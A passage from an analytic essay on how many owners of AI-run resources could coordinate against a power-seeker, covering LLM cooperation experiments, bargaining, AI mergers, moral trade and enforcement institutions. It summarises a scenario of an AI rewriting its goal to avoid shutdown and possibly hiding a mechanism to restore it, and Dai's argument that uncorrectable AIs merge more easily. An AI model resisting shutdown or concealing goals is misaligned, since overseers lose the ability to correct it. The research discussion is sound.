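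Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average, about the same as people in an earlier experiment. The reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4 on average, and five or fewer 69% of the time. Reasoning didn't always lead to free-riding, since o3-mini never contributed so little at medium reasoning effort. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues suggest that better reasoning can push models towards choices that are rational for the individual but harm the group.

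In CoopEval, recent models usually defected whether or not they used reasoning. The two experiments aren't directly comparable, because Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues didn't tell their agents what to aim for, while Tewolde and colleagues told theirs to maximise their own score. An owner who tells an AI agent to maximise its own score may get the free-riding that economic theory predicts rather than the generosity that people show in experiments.

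Telling models that they are similar to the other players only partly solves the problem of cooperation. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), the public goods game was the hardest of the cooperation problems even when models had this information. DeepSeek and Gemma cooperated at most 42% of the time, and Gemma reached that level only when the similarity was 100%.

### Hidden values and unreliable delegates

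Faster negotiation doesn't give owners a reason to be honest about how much they value the defence. Krier suggests a "bargaining club" to stop people from holding out. If a developer wants to build in a neighbourhood, each homeowner privately tells the software the lowest payment they would accept, and the software makes the developer a single offer. Krier argues that nobody gains by exaggerating, because everyone receives the same price and asking for too much could make the deal fail.

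That holds for most homeowners but not for the one who sets the price. Suppose three homeowners would accept 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 dollars. A common price has to be at least 30,000 to satisfy all of them, and the third homeowner can raise it by asking for 35,000. Even if everyone is honest, the developer has to pay 90,000 dollars in total, so a project worth 75,000 to the developer won't go ahead, although the homeowners would have accepted 60,000 between them.

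Paying for a defence has the same difficulty in reverse, because a common charge can't be higher than the least enthusiastic owner will accept. Mailath and Postlewaite's result applies to any voluntary procedure for a large group with independent private values, including one that software completes in a second. Krier also proposes taxing people on the price they claim, which would make exaggerating expensive, but someone would have to be able to collect the tax from unwilling people.

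AI could remove the problem more directly if an owner's agent could prove what the owner really wants. Owners who place little value on the defence would then gladly prove it to pay less, and the others could assume that anyone who refused valued it more. Such proof seems far off, however, because an owner could lie to the agent and many people don't know exactly how much they would pay to be safer.

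Shahidi and colleagues point out that even an honest owner may be unable to explain their preferences fully, and that an agent may misunderstand what the owner does say. They expect both problems to be worse when the owner cares about many things. Someone selling a house mostly wants a high price and a quick sale, while a buyer may care about the commute, the schools, the neighbours and dozens of other details. An owner with complicated moral values is more like the buyer, while a power-seeker that wants only influence is more like the seller and should be easier for its agents to represent accurately.

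Agents can also have biases that their owners don't share. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a simulated market at Microsoft in which AI agents for customers dealt with agents for businesses. The best models came close to the ideal result, but only when their search tools worked perfectly, and they did much worse as the market grew. All the models strongly favoured the first proposal they received, which gave businesses 10 to 30 times as much advantage from responding quickly as from offering better quality.

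A power-seeker could exploit a bias like this by being the first to offer each owner a separate peace deal. If most owners used the same model, one successful trick might work on all of them. Shahidi and colleagues expect more attempts to manipulate agents as people rely on agents for more important decisions.

### Commitments to refuse and to threaten

Binding promises also let holders commit to not helping. Suppose each of the ten holders can make a publicly verifiable commitment never to pay for the defence. Once five have done so, the defence needs all of the other five, and each of them will pay 0.90 to gain 1. Every holder therefore wants to be among the first five to refuse. The defence is still funded if holders can see each commitment before making their own, but not if six or more commit at the same moment.

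The contract that requires all ten signatures has a similar weakness. A holder could commit to signing only if the others covered the entire cost and paid the holder a bonus. The other nine would gain 9 from the defence and pay 4.5 for it, so they might agree to a bonus of almost 4.5. If two holders made this demand, the contract would fail.

Threats become more effective too. The ally whose forest the power-seeker threatened to burn might not have believed the threat, since carrying it out would also hurt the power-seeker. If the power-seeker could hand control to a program that was certain to burn the forest if the ally refused, the ally would have a much stronger reason to give in.

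The ally could protect the forest by committing first to ignore all threats to burn it. A power-seeker that could verify this commitment would gain nothing by making a threat. But if the ally committed to ignoring threats and the power-seeker committed to carrying them out, each without knowing what the other had done, the forest would burn. The advantage goes to whoever can commit first and prove it, so the majority might need to adopt a policy of not giving in, and do so well before any threat arrives.

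Credible payments would help the power-seeker as well, because Dal Bó's trick for buying votes works only if voters believe the buyer's promise. In the example with 99 owners, the power-seeker could prove that it would pay by putting about $50 million in escrow, and it would get nearly all of it back after everyone voted its way. But AI would also make it easier for the owners to sign the kind of binding agreement that defeats the trick.

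Krier suggests using zero-knowledge proofs, which prove a fact without revealing the information behind it, so that people's agents can negotiate without exposing private details. But the same methods might let an owner and the power-seeker hide how they divided the profit from a side deal, and Ali and Liu's schemes for punishing defectors only work if everyone can see this division. The majority might have to give up some of its members' privacy to stop people from using its contracts to betray it.

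### Who gains more from cheap contracts

A power-seeker whose copies all want the same thing doesn't need contracts among them. Making agreements within a group easier therefore mainly helps the majority, and the benefit could be very large. In the earlier contest against an attacker with one unit, contracts that made 99 selfish owners spend like a single owner would raise their chance of winning from 1% to 90%.

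This advantage would be smaller if the power-seeker started out as several AI systems with different goals. They could use contracts to form one coalition, possibly before the majority did. Christiano expected AI systems with simple goals to find it easier to agree on joint projects. If they could also verify one another's code while humans had to rely on courts, they would need less time to build trust.

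Deals between the majority's members and the power-seeker are a bigger concern, because both parties expect to gain but the other owners may lose. In the earlier example of a separate peace, the power-seeker's main difficulty was convincing owners that it would keep its word, and better enforcement would solve that problem. Contracts would help a majority most if they became available early enough for its members to promise not to make a separate peace, and if that promise could be enforced.

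The quality of each side's AI matters too. In CoopEval, contracts raised the average result but divided the gains unevenly. A version of Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning captured 114% of the gain that full cooperation would have brought over universal defection, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 captured 56% and GPT-4o 45%. The estimate for Claude is very uncertain, but some models clearly gained more from the contracts than others. A reader of Krier's essay on the Cosmos Institute website similarly objected that someone with a more powerful agent might be able to cheat any payment system, so a world run by contracts could favour the rich.

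Krier expects the cost of good agents to fall quickly, and he proposes public vouchers to give poor people access to one. He compares agents to phones, since a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's. But phone makers want to sell to as many people as possible, while a power-seeker that owned the best AI would have good reason to keep it for itself.

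## Merging many goals into one

Even with perfect contracts, the members of a majority would remain separate agents, each with a reason to look for loopholes. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, suggested that two AI systems could instead build a third together, give it a compromise between their goals, and transfer everything they own and know to it.

Dai started with the example of two companies that want to cooperate, which can either trade or merge. If they trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each side knows things the other doesn't. Merging avoids some of these problems but adds others, because the managers and employees of the merged company have aims of their own. If AIs merged by building a successor that really had their agreed goal, it would have no such aims. They would only need to check its goal once, while building it, and Dai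 thought this would be much easier than working out what program an existing AI is running.

He concluded that a society of AI systems might voluntarily merge into one agent. Minds that can't merge but can rewrite themselves could instead adopt the same compromise goal, perhaps with a trusted third party to check the changes. That process might stop when two groups remain, because nobody would be left to act as the third party. The majority could still limit the power-seeker's influence if each of its two groups is larger than the power-seeker and they don't fight each other.

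A merger goes further than a contract because it covers events nobody foresaw. Suppose 99 owners each promise to pay for ten guards, and the power-seeker switches to attacking their computers. The owners would then have to negotiate again, and each would have a new chance to free-ride. A merged agent would move the money from guards to computer security. It would also have no allies to fight after a victory, since the parties would have agreed beforehand how much each goal counts.

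The owners still have to negotiate the merger itself. An owner who stays out benefits from the defence it provides, so holding out is as tempting as before.

An AI might also change its goal without a formal merger. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, imagine an AI that wants only paperclips and whose programmers may switch it off. It would break a promise to look after them once it had nothing to fear, so it rewrites its goal to give equal weight to paperclips and to the programmers' wishes. It expects to make more paperclips this way than if they shut it down. Miller and colleagues expect such changes mainly when an AI cares how others will treat it and they can see at least part of its goal. Later in the story, the AI worries that its former self planted a hidden mechanism to restore the old goal, which would be an obvious way to cheat in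 a merger too.

### Efficient compromises as weighted sums

A utility function gives every outcome a number, so that an agent choosing between gambles prefers the one with the higher average. A compromise is efficient, or Pareto optimal, if no alternative would make one party better off without making another worse off.

*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) starts from a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. If two parties agree on how likely each outcome is, an efficient policy for an agent acting for both maximises a fixed weighted sum of their utilities, *w*₁*U*₁ + *w*₂*U*₂. A related proof in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) requires that the agent can choose between policies at random.

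An example shows why randomness matters. Two owners share an island, where one wants a forest and the other wants a town. Each values their own plan at 10 and the other's at 0, and a mixture of trees and houses is worth 4 to each. If these are the only options and the owners can't choose between them at random, the mixture is efficient, because any change would make one owner worse off. But maximizing a weighted sum of their values never selects it. With weights *w* and 1 − *w*, the forest scores 10*w* and the town scores 10(1 − *w*), so at least one of them always scores 5 or more, while the mixture always scores 4.

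If the owners can toss a coin to choose between the forest and the town, each expects 5, so the mixture is no longer efficient and the problem disappears. If the mixture were worth 7 to each, it would beat the coin toss, and equal weights would select it.

The general proof uses the same idea. Each policy is a point on a graph, where each axis shows one party's average utility. Choosing between two policies at random can give any point on the line between them, so the set of possible results has no dents. At every efficient point, some line touches the edge of the set without cutting into it, and its slope gives the weights. Conversely, any policy that maximises a sum with positive weights is efficient, because a change that helped one party and hurt nobody would raise the sum.

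An efficient policy can still be very unfair. Critch points out that a policy serving only the first of two parties is efficient, although two nations would be unlikely to agree to it.

### Choosing the weights

Utility has no natural unit, so equal weights are not necessarily fair. If one owner multiplies all their utilities by a hundred, their preferences stay the same but count for a hundred times as much in the sum. The parties therefore have to agree on a scale as well as on weights.

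John Nash's bargaining solution avoids this difficulty. It measures how much utility each party gains from a deal compared with having no deal, and selects the deal with the highest product of the two gains. If one party multiplies its utilities by a hundred, every product rises a hundredfold, so the choice stays the same.

Suppose two parties can reach any pair of utilities whose squares add up to 100 or less. If neither would get anything without a deal, Nash's solution gives each about 7.1. If the first party would get 3.5 without a deal, the solution gives it 8 and the second party 6. The corresponding weights are inversely proportional to the parties' gains of 4.5 and 6, so the first party has a weight of 4/7 and the second 3/7. The first party gets more weight because it would do better without a deal, whatever the merits of its values.

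It therefore has a reason to exaggerate what it would get without a deal. If it persuades the other party that this is 5, the solution gives it about 8.4 and the other about 5.4. Critch lists such misreporting among the problems a satisfactory method would have to solve, along with parties lying about their beliefs or about how much a decision affects them. A party could also improve its terms without lying, by making the other worse off if there is no deal.

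### When the parties expect different things

Less than two months after proposing mergers, Dai found that two parties won't always both accept a simple weighted compromise (*Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, 2008). He imagined one AI that succeeds only if at least 60% of the universe becomes paperclips, and another that needs at least 60% to become staples. A successor that maximises the sum of their utilities will pursue whichever goal is more likely to succeed, even if the difference is tiny. The AI with the less likely goal can foresee this, so it will refuse to merge.

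Both AIs might agree to a successor that gives each goal about an even chance of being achieved. But a standard rational agent, with one set of probabilities and one utility function, can't prefer a coin toss between two goals to achieving either one for certain. Dai concluded that two rational AI systems might agree to merge only into an agent that is irrational by the standard theory.

The two parties could get around this by having the successor toss the coin before it does anything else and then pursue the winner's goal. They would have to write the toss into its instructions, because the weights alone won't make it do this. Even if they choose weights that make both goals score the same, the successor would have no reason to prefer a fair toss to a biased one.

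In Dai's second example, two AI systems with different beliefs find a safe with a combination lock, and each attempt to open it costs a dollar. Each system values the contents at 3 and the dollar at 2. Each is 90% sure that it knows the combination, but they have different combinations in mind. Acting separately, each would try its own, because the expected value of 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 is more than 2. A successor that averaged their beliefs would give each combination a 45% chance, so an attempt would be worth only 1.35 and it wouldn't try either. The two would therefore refuse to merge.

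Critch showed that when its makers disagree in this way, an efficient successor must use each maker's own beliefs to judge how well an action serves that maker. It must also multiply each maker's starting weight by the probability that maker had assigned to what the successor has since observed.

Suppose two parties start with equal weights, and the successor watches a coin toss. One party thinks the probability of heads is 0.9, and the other thinks it is 0.1. After heads, the ratio of their weights is 0.5 × 0.9 to 0.5 × 0.1, or 9 to 1, and after tails it is 1 to 9. If the first toss is heads and each party keeps the same probability for the second, another head makes the ratio 81 to 1, while a tail makes the weights equal again. The calculation resembles Bayes' rule for updating beliefs, but it changes how much each party's goals count.

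The shift works like a bet that both parties want to make. In Critch and Russell's example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30, whatever its colour. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot halves the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

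No fixed weights can produce this policy. If Alice's weight is between one third and two thirds, the robot always halves the cake, and beyond those limits it always gives the whole cake to the same person. With shifting weights, a red cake raises Alice's weight to 0.9, so giving her all of it scores 27, while halving it scores 20. If each were only 60% sure, giving Alice the whole red cake would score 18, so the robot would still halve it and there would be no bet.

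But Alice and Bob can't both be right. If red and green are in fact equally likely, the bet gives each 15 on average, less than the 20 they would get by sharing. A merger can therefore be efficient according to the parties' own beliefs and still leave all of them worse off on average.

Small differences in forecasting also add up. Suppose one party expects heads 60% of the time and the other 50%, and 60% of the tosses do come up heads. If they started with equal weights, the better forecaster's weight would be about 7.5 times the other's after a hundred tosses and about 550 million times after a thousand. By then, a holder with good values but slightly worse forecasts would have almost no say. A power-seeker that started with 1% of the weight and made the better forecasts would have about 7% after a hundred tosses and nearly all of it after a thousand.

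The majority can avoid this if its members settle their factual disagreements before they merge. When the parties share beliefs, the weights stay fixed, as in Harsanyi's theorem. Critch's result applies to parties who know each other's beliefs and still disagree. He suggests that a party with poorer information might give up some weight in exchange for what the other knows. Members who can't agree could insist on fixed weights, but they may then have to accept a policy that they all expect to be worse.

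### Values that don't fit into a sum

All of this assumes that the parties have utility functions. An agent that wants only influence comes close to having one, but many people with good values don't.

Some owners don't yet know what they want. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) compares moral reflection to walking. Two people who set off from the same spot will still be close together after ten metres, whichever way they go, but may be very far apart after a hundred miles. People have done little moral reflection so far, and their views could move much further apart as they reflect more, take advice from very different AI systems or alter their own minds. An owner who merged now would be committing resources to views formed after little reflection.

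The owner could instead tell the successor to pursue whatever they would want after long reflection. But what they would want may depend on how much weight the reflection gives to their first intuitions and how far it is allowed to take them from their present views. Forethought suspects that most people today would reject the idea of reflecting on what is good overall, expect it not to change their minds, or find their ideally reflective selves alien. Such people might not want a successor that obeyed those selves.

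Absolute constraints are also hard to merge. Suppose an owner who thinks lying is always wrong has 1% of the weight in a merged agent. If that owner gives a lie a finite negative value, a large enough benefit to the others will outweigh it. If the value is infinitely negative, the owner's view decides every choice that might involve a lie, regardless of the other 99%. The parties could instead forbid the merged agent to lie. That may work for one rule, but each extra rule limits everybody's options, and rules can conflict. For example, one owner might forbid all killing, while another thinks it a duty to defend the innocent by force.

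Such an owner may be more flexible than they sound. Ord (2015) points out in *Moral Trade* that someone could think it wrong to tell a lie to prevent suffering, but permissible to persuade someone else to tell it. That person might accept a successor that lies, unless they think that building it would amount to lying themselves.

Preferences can also be incomplete. A person may think that a great forest is neither better nor worse than a great library, and still think so after the forest gains a few trees. An indifferent person would prefer the improved forest to the library, so this person isn't indifferent, and no single utility function describes their view. They could weight several utility functions, one for each ranking they find reasonable, but choosing the weights would require much the same judgment they couldn't make before.

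Even a person with complete, settled preferences would find it hard to write them down, and an AI's goals may be hard to find in its neural network. Critch treats learning the parties' utilities and beliefs as unfinished work. A system could infer what the parties want from their behaviour, but parties that knew this might behave differently to gain more weight in the merged goal.

### Keeping an off switch

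An AI is corrigible if it lets a person shut it down or change how it works. In 2019, Dai argued in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* that a corrigible AI may be unable to merge with one that isn't, or with one that is corrigible in a different way.

Suppose Alice can shut down her AI, but nobody can shut down the AI it wants to merge with. If Alice could shut down the merged AI, she could threaten to do so whenever it served the other AI's goal, so the other AI would have little reason to accept this arrangement. If she couldn't, she would lose her means of correcting mistakes. If Bob could shut down the other AI, he and Alice would face a similar choice. If either of them could stop the merged AI, each could use that power to demand better terms. If stopping it required both of them, Alice couldn't stop it alone if it started to harm her.

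Dai concluded that a safety method meant to keep an AI competitive must also preserve its ability to coordinate with others. Otherwise, careful owners might have AI systems that keep bargaining separately, while AI systems that no one can correct merge. He presented this as a general concern and wasn't sure how many others shared it. The concern is serious for the majority, because people who can't yet specify their values have the most reason to want an off switch.

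Merging could also hurt people who take no part in it. The economist Robin Hanson had compared humans in a world of far more capable robots to retired people choosing a country to live in, who can't offer useful skills and so mostly need others to respect their property. If robots keep the peace among themselves with the same laws that protect humans, humans could live comfortably on their savings. Dai objected that AI systems able to merge wouldn't need laws among themselves, so humans couldn't rely on that protection.

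### Lotteries, shares and votes

People can pool their resources without agreeing on a goal. Christiano suggested that holders who want flexible influence could draw lots for control of the pool, divide what it produces, or keep the power to overrule some of its uses by vote.

Suppose a hundred equally rich owners pool their wealth and agree to draw one name later to decide who controls it. Until the draw, each has a 1% chance of controlling the whole pool, so they all want it to grow and to remain useful for many purposes.

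The lottery suits some values better than others. If twice the resources are worth twice as much to an owner, a 1% chance of everything is worth the same as a certain 1%, so any growth from pooling makes the lottery worthwhile. If value grows only with the square root of resources, a certain 1% is worth a tenth as much as the whole pool, but a 1% chance of the whole pool is worth only a hundredth as much. Pooling would have to multiply total resources by a hundred to make up the difference. An owner who wants as many flourishing civilisations as possible might join, while one who mainly wants to preserve a single community should refuse.

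Dividing the proceeds avoids the gamble. The owners could jointly build power stations and computers, and each take 1% of the output to use as they liked. They would still have to make some decisions together, such as whether to risk a war to protect the power stations.

They could vote on those decisions, but a simple majority vote would let 51 owners take everything from the other 49. The owners could limit votes to a few subjects. They could also require a larger majority, which would make it easier for a minority to hold out. Forethought adds that a majority might ban something a minority values highly, even if the majority cares little about it.

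### Trading on moral differences

Holders can gain from their differences without pooling anything. Ord uses the term "moral trade" for exchanges that are possible because the parties' moral views differ.

In his first example, Victoria is a vegetarian who cares most about animal suffering, and Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight global poverty. Paul agrees to stop eating meat if she gives 1% of her income to the poor. Each makes a fairly small sacrifice and gets something they value more.

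Opponents can trade too. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun rights, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun control. Their donations would largely cancel out, so they give the $2,000 to Oxfam instead. This can work even if each thinks their own campaign is twice as effective as the other's. Each then expects the two political donations to have the same net effect as a single $500 donation to their own campaign. They should both agree to the trade if they think a dollar for Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar for their campaign.

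Moral trade requires much less of people than a merger does. Victoria only has to judge that this deal is better than no deal, not assign a number to every possible future. She can also refuse anything that would break one of her rules. If two people would achieve more together but each prefers their own project, they can toss a coin or one can pay the other, perhaps by donating to a charity the other chooses. In Ord's example, payment is usually the better method.

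Ord sees trust as the main obstacle. Receipts could show Paul that Victoria is making her donations, but he also has to believe that she wouldn't have made them anyway, which receipts can't show and she may not know herself. Someone could even start eating meat in the hope that a vegetarian would pay them to stop. AI systems could easily check the receipts, but they would find it much harder to establish what a person would have done without a deal. A party to Nash bargaining also has a reason to misstate this.

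Forethought thinks the gains could be enormous when people want different kinds of resources. Suppose most people want a pleasant society much like the best of today's, and a smaller group wants as much total wellbeing as possible. The first group could take the Milky Way and the second every other galaxy within reach, and both would get nearly everything they wanted.

Two groups with different values can also share the same resources. If one cares only about bliss and the other mainly about wisdom, they could create a society of people who are both blissful and wise. If this achieved 90% of what each group could do with all the resources, both would do better than by dividing the resources equally, which would give each 50%.

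Similar values can make a deal harder. Two groups that each want to devote the universe to worshipping a different god have no obvious way to combine their aims, and either might trade more easily with someone who cares about the environment. Forethought generally expects small gains from trade when both sides value each additional galaxy as much as the last and each has a very specific best use for it. Such preferences may become more common as people grow rich. They needn't be altruistic, since some people might want ever more copies of themselves.

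The timing of a bargain therefore matters. If people struck one now, many might give up their claims to distant galaxies in return for comfort and security. Once they were very rich, those benefits would add little, and they might want the galaxies as well.

Forethought expects superintelligent AI to make contracts much more reliable, but worries about threats like the one to burn the forest. If bad outcomes matter more than good ones, or take fewer resources to produce, using a small amount of resources to carry out threats could destroy most of the value of the future. Even if nobody carried them out, people with better values might lose most of their resources to extortion, because they would be less willing to make threats themselves.

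Peaceful trade could also shift influence to the power-seeker. Suppose 99 owners each have a galaxy but need only a small part of it for what they currently value. They might sell the rest cheaply to a power-seeker that always wants more. They would all gain by their present standards. But the power-seeker would then control almost everything, and an owner who later discovered a better use for a galaxy would no longer have one.

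## Trusted institutions with power to enforce

In Christiano's argument, the majority keeps its share by matching the power-seeker's strategies. A much stronger majority could also stop a strategy instead of copying it. If one of 100 owners secretly starts building an army, the other 99 don't each need an army, because they could inspect and close the factories. But inspections cost money and make enemies, so each owner would rather leave them to somebody else.

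Private contracts bind only the owners who sign them, but a government can also make the other owners pay. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the three basic ways to solve a free-rider problem are to change which actions are available, change the consequences of those actions, or change what people want. Fencing a common pasture changes the available actions, and fining tax evaders changes the consequences. An authority that defended the majority would probably need to do both.

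### Taxes, inspections and fines

Suppose an authority charges each of the ten holders 0.45 for the defence that costs 4.5 and is worth 1 to each. Every holder gains 0.55. A holder who stays away from the meeting still gets a bill, and a power-seeker can't block the plan by paying one holder to refuse.

The authority can raise the money without knowing what the defence is worth to anyone, but it may spend the money badly. Suppose a defence would cost a thousand owners 2 each, and 400 of them value it at 5 while the other 600 value it at 1. It is worth 2,600 in total and costs 2,000, yet the 600 would lose by it and might vote it down. If instead 600 owners valued it at 2.5 and the rest at nothing, a majority would vote for it even though it cost 500 more than it was worth.

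Owners with different values have a further reason to limit what the authority can decide, because a body that can tax everyone for defence could also tax them to build temples. The owners could restrict it to dealing with dangers that threaten them all, cap the share of their wealth it may take, and require a much larger majority to change either rule.

The authority also has to catch holders who don't pay. If it catches one evader in ten, the penalty for evading a charge of 0.45 has to be more than 4.5. A holder who owns only 1 unit can't pay that much, so the authority would have to catch at least 45% of evaders to deter that holder with fines.

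Fines won't deter a power-seeker that expects to become stronger than the authority, because nobody could collect them after it won. The authority would have to discover the power-seeker's plans and stop them early. That could require powers much more dangerous than the power to tax, such as searching private property, controlling who may own certain weapons or computers, and using force against someone who has not yet attacked anyone.

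### What punishment does to free-riders

In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (1999) tested whether people will punish free-riders at their own expense. They put people in groups of four and gave each person 20 tokens a round. Every token contributed to a common project paid 0.4 tokens to each member, so the group as a whole gained 0.6 tokens while the contributor lost 0.6.

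In half of the rounds, the players could see what each member had contributed and then pay to punish one another. Each punishment point took away 10% of the target's earnings for that round. One point cost the punisher 1 token, and ten points against the same person cost 30. Some groups stayed together for ten rounds. Others changed members every round, so a punisher was very unlikely to benefit if the target behaved better later. If everyone were selfish, nobody would punish, and the option to punish would make no difference.

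| Average contribution out of 20 tokens | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Changing groups, all rounds | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| Changing groups, last round | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Fixed groups, all rounds | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Fixed groups, last round | 3.2 | 18.2 |

In the last round in which members of fixed groups could punish each other, 82.5% contributed everything they had, while 53% of the same people contributed nothing in the last round without punishment. Members who gave at least 14 tokens less than the others received 6.8 punishment points on average, which cost them about two thirds of their earnings for the round. Most people who were punished gave more the next time.

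The punishment was expensive, though. In the first round, groups that could punish earned about 40% less than groups that couldn't. Fixed groups with punishment were earning more than those without it by the fourth round, but changing groups took until the ninth. By the last round, punishment raised earnings by about 20% in the fixed groups and 10% in the changing groups. Based on contributions alone, the gains would have been about 41% and 30%, so fees and fines used up at least half of the benefit even at the end.

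A majority with 60 units of resources would fall behind a power-seeker with 40 if it lost 40% of its resources while learning to cooperate. The same percentage loss would hardly matter to a majority with 99 units against 1.

Some players also punished people who had contributed more than the average (antisocial punishment). Fehr and Gächter list several possible reasons, based on a questionnaire. Some players may have made mistakes or wanted to finish ahead of the others. Free-riders may have punished contributors because they expected contributors to punish them. Others may have wanted revenge for an earlier punishment and guessed wrongly who was responsible, since players couldn't track one another between rounds.

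These problems are a reason to give the job to a court instead of to individual owners. A court can ask for evidence, hear the accused and set a fixed penalty, which makes one accusation less likely to start a feud. But the owners then have to trust the court.

### Agreements with and without sanctions

Sanctions work much better among people who have first agreed on what everyone should do. *Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) tested agreements alone, sanctions alone, and the two together. *Common-Pool Resources and Institutions* (Ostrom, 2002) gives detailed results from a later book by the same three researchers.

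Eight players divided their tokens between a safe option and a shared resource that paid less per token the more the group put in. The group earned most when it put 36 tokens in total into the resource, but selfish players would put in 64 and earn only 39% of the maximum. The players therefore had to hold back, like countries that would all prefer smaller arsenals. The table shows how groups did when each player had 25 tokens a round, which made it easy to overuse the resource.

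| What the players could do | Share of the maximum earned, after fees and fines |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 21% |
| Talk once | 55% |
| Talk before every round | 73% |
| Fine one another without talking | 9% |
| Talk once, then use fines that the experimenters imposed | 67% |
| Talk once, then use fines that the group voted for | 90% |

With fines alone, players used the resource more sensibly, but they fined one another so often that they ended up poorer than groups with no fines. In groups that voted for fines, players broke their agreements 4% of the time, compared with 25% in groups that talked once and had no fines. But the 90% figure covers only groups that chose to adopt fines, and these may have been more cooperative from the start.

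Talking helped the players find the best plan, and it also let them make promises, build trust, and scold the group if someone had cheated. Ostrom describes an experiment by Moir in which the researcher simply told the players which plan would earn the group most. This changed their behaviour for only one round. An AI adviser that gave every owner the same excellent plan might therefore achieve little if the owners never promised one another to follow it.

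Experimental results are mixed on how much sanctions add to an agreement. *Common-Pool Resources and Institutions* reports that imposed fines raised earnings from 55% to 67% of the maximum when players had talked once. But *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance* describes an experiment in which punishment between players didn't increase cooperation, whether or not they could make agreements. Non-binding agreements worked significantly better. The players in Ostrom's experiments met face to face in groups of eight, whereas thousands of owners would have to talk through representatives and might trust each other less.

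### When people govern themselves

Outside the laboratory, people sometimes run their own shared institutions. Ostrom cites a study by Lam of 150 irrigation systems in Nepal, some run by farmers and others by a government agency. The farmers' systems were in better condition, delivered more water and grew more food, even after Lam allowed for differences such as terrain and size. They did so although the farmers built their dams from mud, trees and stones, and many of the government's systems had better engineering. The farmers could make their own rules, appoint monitors and punish people who broke the rules.

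The comparison can't show that self-government caused the whole difference, but it suggests that enforcement works better when the people subject to the rules also make them. These farmers also had much more in common than owners who want to do different things with a galaxy. Most of the farmers owned less than a hectare, and they wanted water for the same crops at the same times of year.

Ostrom lists conditions that make users more likely to organise. Their livelihoods depend heavily on the resource, they care about the future, and they trust one another to keep promises. They understand how their actions affect each other, and some of them have experience of running an organisation. Richer and poorer users have similar interests, and no outside authority overrules the group. The resource has clear boundaries, is predictable, and is neither ruined nor so plentiful that organising is pointless.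 Users can easily tell what condition it is in.

A majority that faces a power-seeker would meet some of these conditions. All its members have a stake in surviving, and those who care about the long-run future have good reason to be patient. But the threat can be harder to observe than the water level in a farmer's canal, because a power-seeker can hide its weapons or plans. Ostrom also warns that users usually organise only after they notice a serious shortage, and may adapt too slowly if conditions change quickly. A majority that waited for clear evidence of danger might start building its institutions only after the power-seeker had become too strong.

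The farmers' systems also show that monitors need a reward for their work. In a model of irrigation that Ostrom developed with Weissing, farmers limit water theft only if monitors gain enough from catching thieves to make watching worthwhile. The reward could be money or the satisfaction of stopping a cheat. But monitors who keep the fines they collect have a reason to accuse innocent people.

Enforcement is therefore a public good too. Every holder benefits when someone else pays to monitor and punish cheats. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that penalties exchange one free-rider problem for another, more tolerable one. The second problem is often smaller, because a credible threat rarely has to be carried out. If inspectors for the ten holders cost 0.2 in total, each holder would pay 0.02, compared with 0.45 for the defence itself. A tax can cover both, but someone has to set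 up the tax office before it has any revenue.

Anger seems to help people over this first step. Fehr and Gächter asked people to imagine meeting a member who had contributed 2 francs to the project when the rest of the group had contributed 14, 16 and 18. Their median anger was 6 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 4 when the others had contributed only 3, 5 and 7. Angry people may punish a free-rider even if they gain nothing by it. An AI agent told only to maximise its owner's wealth wouldn't, so owners who left these decisions to AI could lose a source of enforcement that needs no taxes.

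### An authority that becomes the danger

The philosopher Thomas Hobbes thought people would accept a ruler because life without one would be a war of all against all. They would still disagree about who should rule, since each possible ruler suits some people better than others. Hobbes concluded that the ruler's power had to be undivided and unlimited. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that political scientists have mostly rejected this conclusion, because unlimited power includes the power to persecute opponents. People have more to fear from losing a struggle over who rules when the ruler has more power.

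In the simple contest with linear costs, two equal sides together spend half the value of the prize fighting over it. Two such blocs within the majority would use up 5 units fighting for control of an authority that could spend 10 of their 99 units, and nearly 50 if it could spend them all. Limiting the authority's powers would therefore reduce how much the majority spends on infighting, as well as protect it from a tyrant.

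But an authority must be strong enough to restrain the power-seeker, and may then be strong enough to seize power itself. The danger depends on how strong the power-seeker already is. Suppose there are 100 units in the world, and a side's chance of winning a conflict equals its share of the units involved. The owners give the authority enough units to beat the power-seeker 75% of the time, and keep the rest.

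| Power-seeker holds | Authority needs | Owners keep | Owners' chance if they unite against the authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 96 | 97% |
| 5 | 15 | 80 | 84% |
| 10 | 30 | 60 | 67% |
| 20 | 60 | 20 | 25% |

A guardian much weaker than the owners is enough against a power-seeker with 1 unit. Against one with 20 units, the owners have to give the guardian most of what they own, and they couldn't easily take it back. Waiting until the danger is obvious would therefore require them to give up more and make the guardian more dangerous.

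The last column also assumes that the owners can unite, but they may have created the authority because they couldn't. If each owner left the others to resist a tyrant, even the 96 units in the first row might not protect them. The authority is therefore safe only if the owners can still act together without it, for example through local governments that raise their own money.

The owners could also divide the authority among several agencies. If three agencies held 10 units each, any two could unite against a third that tried to take over, and would win two thirds of the time. But the agencies would have to work together against the power-seeker, which could involve the same delays and quarrels as an alliance of owners. Two of the agencies might also agree to share power and attack the third.

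A power-seeker might prefer to capture the authority instead of fighting it. It could bribe officials, deceive them, or get its own candidates elected. In the third row of the table, a power-seeker with 10 units would control 40 after capturing the authority, against the owners' 60. It would also control the tax office and might be able to order the owners to disarm.

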